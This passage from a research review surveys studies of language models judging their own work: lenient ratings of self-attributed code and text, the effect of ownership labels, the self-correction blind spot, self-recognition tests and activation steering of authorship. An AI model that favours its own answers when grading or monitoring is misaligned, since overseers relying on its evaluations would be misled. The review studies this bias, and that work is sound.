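The appendix to the same paper describes a multiple-choice test that could help explain why a model might rate an option higher after choosing it. The model may favour its own choice, or it may rate any option higher when a prompt singles it out. In the test, the model rates every option from 0 to 10, chooses one, and rates them all again. The researchers can also single out options that the model didn't choose. If the model favours its own choice, the chosen option's rating should rise more than the others.

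The questions included 1,200 from the maths and science parts of MMLU. Khullar and colleagues report that models gave extra weight to the option they had selected, but that this bias was weaker and varied more between models than the bias for code. They attribute the weakness to off-policy material, but multiple-choice answers are only partly off-policy, since the model chooses from options written by the exam's authors.

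They also constructed 1,000 questions with no correct answer, to control for knowledge. On an ordinary question, a model might raise its rating because choosing made it examine the options more carefully. On an unanswerable question, careful examination can't reveal a correct option, so a selective rise would be much stronger evidence of bias. The paper gives no separate result for these questions.

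A table in the appendix also ranks ten models by how much their harmfulness ratings of off-policy essays about ethical dilemmas changed when the prompt implied that the model had written the essay. By the table's definition, only three models became more lenient, and the largest such shift was 0.74 points, by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma 3 27B became 2.42 points harsher. According to the main text, however, lenient shifts were more common than harsh ones. The table's signs may be reversed, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

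### Removing the writing style

Code reflects how its author writes and solves problems, so a model that treats its own patch differently could be responding to familiar phrasing or to an approach it favours. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in phrasing by having models choose from existing sentences instead of writing their own. They gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, covering events, characters, settings and style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and repeated the task 30 times.

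Every sentence came from the shared pool, so only the choice of sentences could reveal which model had made a selection. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the five most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The same ten models then judged all 300 selections without labels. They scored each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the ingredients depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point). Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than others'. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5, but Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models scored their own significantly lower.

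Much of this reflects how good the selections were. Kimi's selections also ranked among the best for nearly every other judge. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a model with separate terms for the severity of the judge, the general quality of the selecting model's choices, and the particular selection:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\beta_S\cdot\text{own}+u_{\text{judge}}+u_{\text{selector}}+u_{\text{selection}}$$

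Here "own" is 1 when a model judges its own selection and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_S$ is the self-preference that remains after these adjustments. It was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.00 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores.

Removing two judges that scored their own and others' selections almost alike eliminated the effect, probably because a judge that scores everything alike appears to favour itself whenever the other judges rate its selections poorly. Excluding judges after seeing their scores is somewhat questionable, so Chae and colleagues also kept all ten and let the effect differ between them. The average effect was still 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.44), and it varied widely between judges (standard deviation 0.41). The data therefore show no common self-preference in blind judging, though individual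 models may favour or penalise their own choices.

### Adding true and false labels

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the same judge had scored almost equally in the blind test. The average scores differed by at most 0.25 points, and the scores on each of the four criteria by at most one point. Each judge had 40 such pairs and scored every selection separately, with three repetitions. Every selection was presented once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

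The average scores were as follows.

| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge selected it | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model selected it | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, regardless of who had made the selection. The real author's identity had an effect of 0.02 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The label effect was largest for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53), and smaller for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29).

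The lack of an effect from the real author is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge scored equally without labels. They therefore expected equal scores for the two authors and treated the result as a check that the matching had worked. The matching did not guarantee that $L_{\text{own}}$ and $L_{\text{other}}$ would be similar, but they were, at 0.42 and 0.43. A false label worked as well as a true one, in clear contrast to the results for code.

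The next table shows how far each judge's average score moved from its blind baseline under each of the two labels. Brackets mark changes that are not statistically significant.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
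| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | (+0.10) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | (−0.02) |
| GPT-5.5 | (−0.02) | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Six raised the score under their own label and lowered it under the other. DeepSeek and Claude only raised it under their own label, GPT-5.5 only lowered it under the other label, and Llama lowered it under both, but less under its own.

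Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted 0.28. About two thirds of the gap is therefore a penalty on work labelled as another model's. The calibration results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues hinted at something similar. The penalty may have little to do with the judge itself, since judges may score text lower whenever it is attributed to "another language model", as a kind of author. Chae and colleagues cite work by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges ranked text labelled as a language model's below text labelled as a human's or an expert's. Adding the label "a human author" to the experiment would show how much of the penalty applies to language models in general.

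When labels name particular models, the models' reputations can also affect the scores. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of who had written the text. Claude scored its own text 28 percentage points lower when the label credited it to Gemini. Gemini scored its own text harshly when it was correctly labeled. A preference for one's own name would not produce Gemini's low scores, which is why Chae and colleagues used labels that named no model.

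### The same labels on research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the label experiment with full-length text. Each of the ten models wrote nine research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote all 90 in a common style. The judges scored them on scales from 1 to 10. The table shows how much an "own" label changed each score compared with an "other" label.

| Criterion | Change | p-value |
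|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.196 | below 0.001 |
| Novelty | +0.244 | 0.003 |
| Excitement | +0.206 | below 0.001 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.047 | 0.202 |
| Feasibility | −0.116 | 0.016 |

The real author again made no significant difference. The label had a smaller effect than it did for story ingredients, and for feasibility the effect reversed. Chae and colleagues conclude that the label doesn't simply make judges more generous. Perhaps a judge that finds a proposal more novel also considers it harder to carry out. The reversal might also be chance, since with five criteria a cautious reader would want a p-value below 0.01. The criteria most relevant to self-evaluation of answers are expected effectiveness and feasibility, because they resemble predictions of fact. Neither shows a clear bias in the judge's favour.

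### Do explicit labels matter?

Khullar and colleagues found that stating the author had little effect, whereas Chae and colleagues found that it shifted every judge's scores. Part of the conflict comes from the different scales. A change of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 covers about 7% of the scale, while the half point that Khullar and colleagues treat as negligible covers 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. The overall change for research proposals covers only about 2% and would have fallen within that half point. Khullar and colleagues were also comparing explicit labels with the much larger effect of the assistant turn, while Chae and colleagues collected 4,800 scores and could detect a small effect. A label could therefore have a real effect that is still far smaller than that of a previous turn.

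Differences between the tasks probably explain some of what remains. A judge can find a security flaw in code regardless of who wrote it, but whether twenty story ingredients add up to something original is a matter of taste, and a judge with little else to go on may rely more on the label. The smaller effects on effectiveness and feasibility fit this explanation, but coherence scores still shifted by 0.29 points, even though coherence is arguably the least subjective of the story criteria.

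The wording differed too. Khullar and colleagues used short phrases such as "rate your action". The prompt in the story experiment described the selection as the judge's own, made earlier "as most useful for writing a single fictional narrative". This wording also indicates that the judge once considered these ingredients the best available, which could count as evidence of quality. The position of the material can't explain the conflicting results, because both studies put the explicit label in the request, with no earlier assistant turn. But the models differ, and those in the story experiment are newer.

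Neither study reports how an explicit label alone affects ratings of correctness, and the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues doesn't isolate that effect either. A direct test would put the longer label from the story experiment on code patches and ask whether the patches are correct.

### The same mistake in two places

A model's corrections may also show how it evaluates an answer, even when it gives no rating. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. He used 286 trivial questions with wrong answers such as "1 + 1 is 3", 1,313 school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 maths solutions with genuine mistakes by language models. Almost none of this material was written by the model being tested.

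These are the average shares of right final answers for 14 open models that don't reason at length before they reply.

| Material | Error in the user turn | Error in the model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| School maths, inserted mistakes | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| Maths, genuine mistakes | 62.0% | 20.0% |

Tsui calls the relative loss the "self-correction blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user turn}}$$

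A blind spot of 100% means that the model never corrects errors in its own reply that it can correct in a user's message. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Among closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4% and Claude 3.5 Haiku had one of 52.5%. The models had the knowledge to fix most of these errors, since they corrected them when they appeared in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the blind spot.

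But this gap doesn't isolate ownership bias. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to start a new reply, and correcting the user is a natural way to begin. When "The answer is 3" is in its own reply, the model can stop there, since the answer looks complete and nobody has asked whether it is right. Qwen3 14B, with its reasoning switched off, recovered from only 0.4% of the trivial errors in its own reply, which looks much more like stopping than like a belief that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the implied author from the position of the error, and he limits his claims to the conversational role.

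He also looked for traces of this role inside two small models. He measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between when the error was in its own reply and when it was in the user turn, then subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model processed its own reply. For Llama 3.1 8B on the school maths problems, recovery rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The model recovered in 65.2% of cases when the error was in the user turn, so the adjustment closed a little under half of the gap. The internal difference therefore helps to cause the failure, but, like the experiment, it does not separate role from position.

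*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) goes further and argues that the main cause is the role in which the error appears, and that the word "Wait" is incidental. On this view, the model can revise the content of its own text but can't readily criticise that text as a separate object. The blind spot would then be different from overconfidence. A model might fail to correct a sentence in its reply but still rate that sentence low when asked.

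### When the mistakes are the model's own

Tsui also collected errors that three small models had actually made and left uncorrected. When he showed a model its own errors in the user turn, it corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the questions. It isn't fair to compare this with the 62% to 91% for the errors in the table above, since questions that a model got wrong are harder for it than questions that anyone got wrong. Leaving out the two sets of olympiad-level problems in one of the sources raised the rate only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

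Who actually wrote the answer therefore matters for a reason that has little to do with favouritism. Moving an answer to the user turn can remove the effect of the label, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacked when it made the mistake. This was less of a problem for the coding models that Khullar and colleagues tested, which could recognise nearly all of their faulty patches once the patches appeared in a new conversation.

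Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before replying, showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Some recovered slightly more often from errors in their own reply than from errors elsewhere. Their training texts are full of words such as "Wait" and "But", while the typical example in ordinary chat training contains none. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on just 5,306 examples from a reasoning model, the blind spot shrank by 76%.

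Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that the bias in ratings persisted in reasoning models. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias when it judged how harmful code was. These findings are compatible if training on corrections teaches a model to interrupt a faulty line of thought but not to grade a finished answer more severely.

### Why would the real author matter for code and not for stories?

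Results differ most for answers that the model did not write. For code, implying that the model was the author usually had little effect unless it was true. For story ingredients, a false label was enough to produce the bias, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found large effects with exam options that the model had never generated.

One explanation is that some material reveals who wrote it. An exam option or a list of ready-made sentences contains no wording that could contradict the assistant label. The research proposals had lost most of their individual style when Claude Haiku rewrote them. A code patch is longer, and a model may detect that it would have written the patch differently, in which case the transcript would not lead it to treat the patch as its own. Khullar and colleagues also found clear shifts for ready-made computer actions that the model had not generated, and an action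 such as opening a link reveals little about who chose it.

Tsui's maths solutions fit this explanation less well. They contain several steps of someone else's reasoning, yet the gap was larger for the school maths solutions than for the one-line answers. The explanation could still be right, because continuing a text is a different task from rating it. The researchers could test it by having a third model rewrite each patch without changing what the code does. If the wording convinces a model that a patch is its own, the rewrite should remove most of the extra leniency toward its own code. The explanation also assumes that a model can tell its own code from another model's without being told who wrote it.

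## Can models recognise text that they wrote?

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by another model or a person. Researchers usually test it in one of two ways. In a pairwise test, the model sees two responses to the same task and picks the one it wrote. In an individual test, the model sees one response and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy in a pairwise test. In an individual test, the chance level depends on the mix of texts. If the model wrote half of them, guessing gives 50%, and so does always answering "yes". If the model wrote one in ten, always answering "no" gives 90%.

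### Passing without self-knowledge

A model can beat chance without knowing anything about its own writing, for instance by claiming whichever text is better. Suppose models A and B both do this and agree on which text is better. They then pick the same text from every pair, and exactly one of them is right. If $a_{AB}$ is how often A picks its own text over B's,

$$a_{AB}+a_{BA}=1$$

The stronger model might score 80% and appear to recognise its own text, while the weaker one scores 20%. A strong model's high score is therefore weak evidence of self-recognition until the weaker model is tested too.

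A model that tends to write more than its rivals can pass a recognition test by picking the longer text. Comparisons with human writing are easy because the model only has to notice the style of a chatbot, which it shares with other chatbots. When a model judges one text at a time, it may claim to have written nearly every text or nearly none, which researchers can see only if they score its own texts and other texts separately.

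### Three early studies

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model on summaries of 2,000 news articles. Each model was given an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person, and had to pick its own. Each pair was shown in both orders. Without any training for the task, all three models scored above 50%, and GPT-4 reached 73.5%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from human ones, and GPT-3.5 did poorly at telling its own from GPT-4's. If the models were simply claiming the better summary, they would rank in much the same order, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's.

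Accuracy fell when the models saw one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 could still distinguish authors to any real extent, but it gave "yes" a very low probability for every summary, including its own. Panickssery and colleagues scored the models by comparing these probabilities across summaries, so a model could score well while answering "no" every time.

After fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could pick out their own summary from a pair more than 90% of the time, and the skill carried over to articles from a different news source. The summaries must therefore contain enough clues to identify their authors, even if the models made little use of them before fine-tuning. Recognition also correlated with self-preference, which is why the study attracted so much attention.

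*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) based its test on the security questions that companies use to identify customers. Ten models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, wrote questions whose answers should help them recognise themselves. One question asked for any entity, real or imagined, and three of its attributes. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose. After the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, each model had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

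To compare tests with different numbers of answers, they assumed that a model gives each answer a normally distributed score and picks the highest. The scores average 0 for other models' answers and $X$ for its own, so $X$ measures how well it recognises itself. With two answers,

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 62% with two answers means that $X$ is about 0.43. The same ability would give only about 31% with five answers, where guessing gives 20%.

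When asked which answer it had written, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. If both models had simply chosen by the same standard of quality, these figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 118%, but the surplus may only mean that GPT-3.5 chose more erratically. In general, weaker models claimed stronger models' answers, and the resulting order of models roughly matched a public ranking of ability. The order barely changed when Davidson and colleagues asked models which answer they preferred instead. The researchers concluded that models pick the answer they consider best, and found no consistent self-recognition.

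Some models did well on some questions, often because of how they opened their answers. Llama 3 70B tended to compliment the user, and Opus often began by explaining that as an AI it couldn't really answer. With answers of up to 100 words, Opus recognised 82% of its answers that had an introductory remark and 62% of those that didn't. It's debatable whether this is a flaw in the test, since a model that identifies its answers by their opening compliments is still recognising part of its own style.

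Length raised the same question in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024), which tested a small chat model. The model did surprisingly well on pairs of texts, but its own texts were usually longer than the others. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still tell its writing from human writing, but mostly not from other models' writing. Its base model failed even against human writing. The base model also used length, but it treated shorter texts as its own. The chat model may therefore have learned from its training that it writes at length, in which case trimming kept it from using real self-knowledge as well as a shortcut.

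### A direction for "I wrote this"

Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for self-recognition in the chat model's internal activity. They took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, that the model had attributed correctly, and calculated the average difference in activity between the model's texts and the human ones. This difference is a vector, a direction in which the activity can move.

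Adding enough of the vector to the middle layers while the model answered could make it claim to have written every text it saw, and subtracting the vector could make it deny writing any of them. In one example, the model first attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, but said it had written the report itself once the vector was added. Applying the vector only to the text under review, and not to the answer, also shifted the verdict, so the vector affects how the model reads a text and not just which word it outputs.

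Removing the vector from the answer reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, whether or not it had written the text. This shows that the vector affects whether the model claims a text, but is much weaker evidence that it helps the model to be right. The texts that matched the vector best were cheerful and conversational, while the worst matches were unpleasant or technical. Chat training encourages the first kind of writing and discourages the second. A model that relied on this contrast could tell its own writing from a journalist's but would have trouble telling it from another friendly chatbot's, which is roughly what happened with the trimmed texts.

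### Why the results conflict

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies disagreed largely because they used different tests. They had 21 models try to identify their own responses to 250 prompts covering summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. Models were typically more accurate when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and when the texts were in the user turn rather than the assistant turn. The lower accuracy in the assistant turn is unsurprising, since the assistant label implies that the model wrote the rival's text too.

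Models recognised their own text with almost perfect accuracy when tested against much weaker models, but their accuracy fell below 50% against stronger ones. The researchers measured each model's strength by its Elo score, a rating based on people's votes between chatbot answers. In paired comparisons, the models and tasks with high recognition accuracy were also the ones where a model most often judged its own text better. Depending on the task, one measure accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other.

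St. Amand and colleagues then estimated how accurate each model would be against a rival of equal strength. The table counts models with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. "Clearly above" means that the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 50%.

| Test | Evaluated | Above 50% | Clearly above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, user turn | 23 | 21 | 17 |
| Single texts, user turn | 23 | 19 | 19 |
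| Pairs, assistant turn | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Single texts, assistant turn | 12 | 8 | not given |

In the last row, every estimate is within five percentage points of 50%. The other rows suggest that most models can do more than pick the text that people would like best. But two texts with equal Elo scores may not seem equally good to the judge. A model that prefers its own style would pick its own text over an equally rated one, and so pass the test without recognising which text it wrote. The close link between recognition and preference makes this quite plausible.

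### Which model, or which family?

Recognising that some version of Claude wrote a text is easier than identifying which version. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the harder task by asking ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether they had written each text. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. The models were right 82.1% of the time for texts of about 100 words and 72.3% for texts of about 500 words, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

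That baseline is harsh, because a model that judges 70% of its own texts and 70% of the others correctly has some ability but an accuracy of only 70%. The F1 score is fairer because it combines the share of claimed texts that were the model's own with the share of its own texts that the model claimed. This model would have an F1 score of 0.32, and none of the ten reached 0.30. Even F1 doesn't measure ability that a model doesn't express, and GPT-5 almost never claimed a text, reasoning in one case that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea".

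Bai and colleagues also asked the models to pick the author from a list of all ten. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever picked themselves.

This task requires a model to identify its own name as well as its style. All the models except GLM-4.5 could reliably name their own family, but GPT-5 sometimes treated "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet. A model's training data may predate any public text that uses its final name, so it can fail to name itself even if the text it is judging seems familiar.

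Related models also write alike. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a simple classifier trained on model outputs identified the family 80.4% of the time and the individual model 49.6% of the time. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that models identified members of their own family better than members of other families. Part of that advantage could come from a habit of naming their own family, because the result also uses F1 scores, and a model that always named its own family would score above zero for that family and zero for all others.

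Recent models are far better at identifying which family of models wrote a text. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Without a list of candidates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%, and the two models usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's. A habit of naming famous developers would raise accuracy for the first group and lower it for the second, but it wouldn't help the models tell Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apart.

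Desai and colleagues did not ask the models whether they had written a text. A Claude model that recognises Anthropic's style and knows that it is Claude could infer that a text came from its family, but by the same reasoning it would often mistake Kimi K3's texts for its family's. It would not need privileged access to itself to make this inference, since Gemini can identify Claude's writing just as well. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) found that none of 15 models detected its own texts better than every other model's, although nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, detected their own better than those of the average rival of the same generation.

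The best current models can therefore almost always identify which of the three best-known developers a text came from. The evidence that a model can distinguish its own text from that of an equally good model is much weaker, especially when it sees only one text.

### Different treatment without a report

A model can fail an individual test and still process its own text differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read their own and each other's responses to the same prompts. They measured the entropy of each model's predictions, which is lower when the model is more certain of the next token. Every model was most certain when it read its own text. The effect was absent in models with about two billion parameters, grew with model size, and did not appear in a base model.

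A model can respond differently to its own text without representing "I wrote this". G. and Lindsey traced part of this effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, which influences how certain the next prediction is. Few tokens in a model's own text are surprising to it, so its predictions can become more certain.

The researchers then tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could report that someone had tampered with its reply. For instance, they asked it to think of a food but started its answer with "Haggis is", and later asked whether it had written that opening itself. Across five subjects, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had inserted the opening. The researchers next replaced its internal record of the question with that of a question specifically about haggis. The probability dropped below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. The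 model had apparently compared its reply with what the question had led it to intend.

G. and Lindsey split this replacement into one part that carried the signals for surprise and entropy and another that carried everything else. The second part reproduced the full effect on the verdict, and the first had none. So the verdict relies on different information from the signal that affects the model's certainty, and one could work without the other. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models compare output with earlier intentions, and suggests that self-recognition might work this way. But an inserted opening that changes the subject is easy to detect, whereas a rival's answer may say just what the model would have said.

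*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tests whether 25 open-weight models distinguish their own messages from other text in their internal activity, and whether they can recognise those messages when asked. Thirteen models made the internal distinction. Seven of those 13 could also recognise their messages, and none of the other 12 could. If the seven were distributed at random among the 25 models, all of them would fall within the 13 only about 0.4% of the time. The internal distinction therefore seems necessary for recognition but not sufficient.

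In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to use a model's internal activity to improve its answers about whether it had written a text. Qwen3 8B averaged 39.4% accuracy when shown one text at a time, although its internal activity differed between its own texts and others. The researchers trained a classifier on this activity, using labelled examples, and used its output to push the model toward "yes" or "no", which raised accuracy to 83.25%. They describe this as awakening an ability, but the classifier made the decision. The result shows that the model's activity contains information about authorship, but not that the model would use this information without the classifier.

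Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to information lost when the model converts its internal activity into words. But any yes-or-no answer discards most of that activity, so this doesn't explain why the part about authorship is lost. A simpler explanation is that ordinary chat training gives a model little practice at saying which texts it wrote. The large gains from a few hundred training examples fit this explanation, although the training may also have taught the models to use new clues. Bai and colleagues suggest that developers may deliberately train commercial models not to recognise themselves.

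A coding model could therefore be more lenient toward its own patch and still be unable to report that it wrote the patch. Even if a model scores poorly on recognition tests, the wording of its answer may still be the reason it is lenient. But G. and Lindsey measured models' certainty about the next token, not their ratings of answers, so their experiment can't show whether the same signal raises ratings.

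## Do models prefer their own answers, and how much of the preference is deserved?

A model that reads its own text with unusual certainty may not rate that text highly. A more direct test is to have models judge several answers to the same question, including their own, and count how often each model prefers its own answer. The result matters because developers use language models to grade other models' answers, and the judge's own answers are sometimes among those graded.

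In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 and an early version of Claude chose their own answers more often than human voters chose them, but the researchers considered their data too limited to call this a bias. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a model's bias toward its own answer grew over rounds of self-refinement, in which the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answer. A model that rewrites an answer to suit its own judgment may raise its own rating of the answer faster than it improves the answer.

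### Recognition and preference

Trying to explain the preference, Panickssery and colleagues took the models they had tested on recognising their own news summaries and asked them which of two summaries was better. If two models agreed about every pair of summaries, the average probabilities they gave to their own would add up to 1, as in the recognition test. For every pair of models, the sum was above 1, so when they disagreed, they tended to favour their own work. This test needs no human ratings, but it can't show which model is wrong. The sum would also exceed 1 if two models had different tastes and each wrote summaries to suit its own. The weaker judges' choices also depended heavily on the order of the summaries. When the order was swapped, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices, GPT-3.5 58% and GPT-4 25%.

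Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and tested their preferences again. The better a model had become at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relation was roughly linear. Fine-tuning could have justified this preference by improving the summaries, but judges slightly favoured the ones the original models wrote.

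The fine-tuning makes it hard to establish that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. The tests for recognition and preference both show the model the same two summaries and ask it to answer "1" or "2". Fine-tuning rewards the model for choosing its own summary in the recognition test, and it may keep doing so when asked which summary is better. The link between recognition and preference would then come from the fine-tuning, and might be weak or absent in a model that hasn't had it.

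A control in the same study adds to this doubt. The researchers trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing summaries by length or number of vowels, or always answering "1". The recognition and preference scores of these models fell on the same line as those of the models trained for recognition. Panickssery and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning did not introduce a confounding effect. But learning to compare vowel counts does not teach a model who wrote a summary. If the two scores still rise and fall together, something other than recognition may be driving both, such as how decisively the model answers any question in this format.

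The correlation across individual pairs of summaries doesn't help much either. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, measured whether a model's preference for its own summary was strongest where it recognised the summary most confidently. On one of the two news datasets, after training on 500 articles, tau rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

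Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove their hypothesis. They also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary had their own label. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset or for Llama 2. This is evidence of ownership bias in some cases, but it is weak evidence about blind judging, where a model would have to identify its text from the wording.

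### Checking who was right

None of these experiments shows which text was better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers: maths problems (MATH500), MMLU questions and short Python programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

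Models that solved more of the tasks chose their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82) and were more accurate judges (0.71 to 0.90). To find out how much of the preference was deserved, Chen and colleagues looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When the largest Qwen and Llama judges voted for their own answers to the maths problems, those answers were right about 97% and 95% of the time. On MMLU and code, the figures were between 81% and 89%. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better.

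That conclusion is fair as a description of the votes, but it doesn't show that the judges were impartial. Let $w$ be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is the right one. Let $g$ be the rate at which it votes for its own answer when that answer is right, and $h$ the rate when it is wrong. Then the deserved share of its votes for itself is

$$\frac{wg}{wg+(1-w)h}$$

A judge that always votes for itself has $g=h=1$, so this share is just $w$. If its own answer is the right one in 95% of the pairs, 95% of its votes for itself are deserved, even if it ignores the other answer. The share therefore rises as a model gets better at maths, whether or not it becomes a fairer judge.

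The rate $h$ doesn't have this problem, since it only covers cases where the judge is wrong to choose its own answer. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer over a right one in 86% of cases on the maths problems and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models made this mistake at a higher rate on both tasks, though they gave fewer wrong answers. The relation was weaker for code. Chen and colleagues contrast these rates with how often the same judge chose its own answer overall, which was 55% on the maths problems and 52% on MMLU. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the overall rate includes questions that both models got right, where a tie is a natural verdict.

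A high $h$ could also come from a factual error rather than bias, since a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will choose "Sydney" whoever wrote it. Strong models may simply be more consistent in their mistakes, since they rarely get a question wrong by guessing.

### The same failure by another model

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. Their starting point is the usual measure of bias, which subtracts the share of comparisons the judge deserves to win from the share of its vote it gives to itself. With the symbols above,

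$$\text{bias}=wg+(1-w)h-w=(1-w)h-w(1-g)$$

The first term on the right is the credit the judge gave its own worse answers, and the second is the credit it failed to give its better ones.

Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons. The judge gives its own answer an average vote of 0.85 when that answer is better and 0.45 when it's worse. Its overall average vote for itself is $0.60\times0.85+0.40\times0.45=0.69$, so its bias is $0.69-0.60=0.09$. The decomposition gives the same result, $0.18-0.09=0.09$.

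But a judge can get such a figure just by judging badly. One that flips a coin has $g=h=0.5$, so its measured bias is $0.5-w$. It appears to favour itself by 20 points if it deserves to win 30% of the comparisons, and to be biased against itself by the same amount if it deserves to win 70%.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore took the comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse and replaced that answer with another model's losing answer to the same question, keeping the opposing answer the same. Neither answer was now the judge's own, so its vote for the replacement shows how often it picks a worse answer in general. If the judge in the example gives the replacements an average vote of 0.40, its average vote for its own answers is 0.05 higher. Its own answer is worse in 40% of comparisons, so this excess explains 0.02 of the 0.18 in undeserved credit, and weak judging explains the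 other 0.16.

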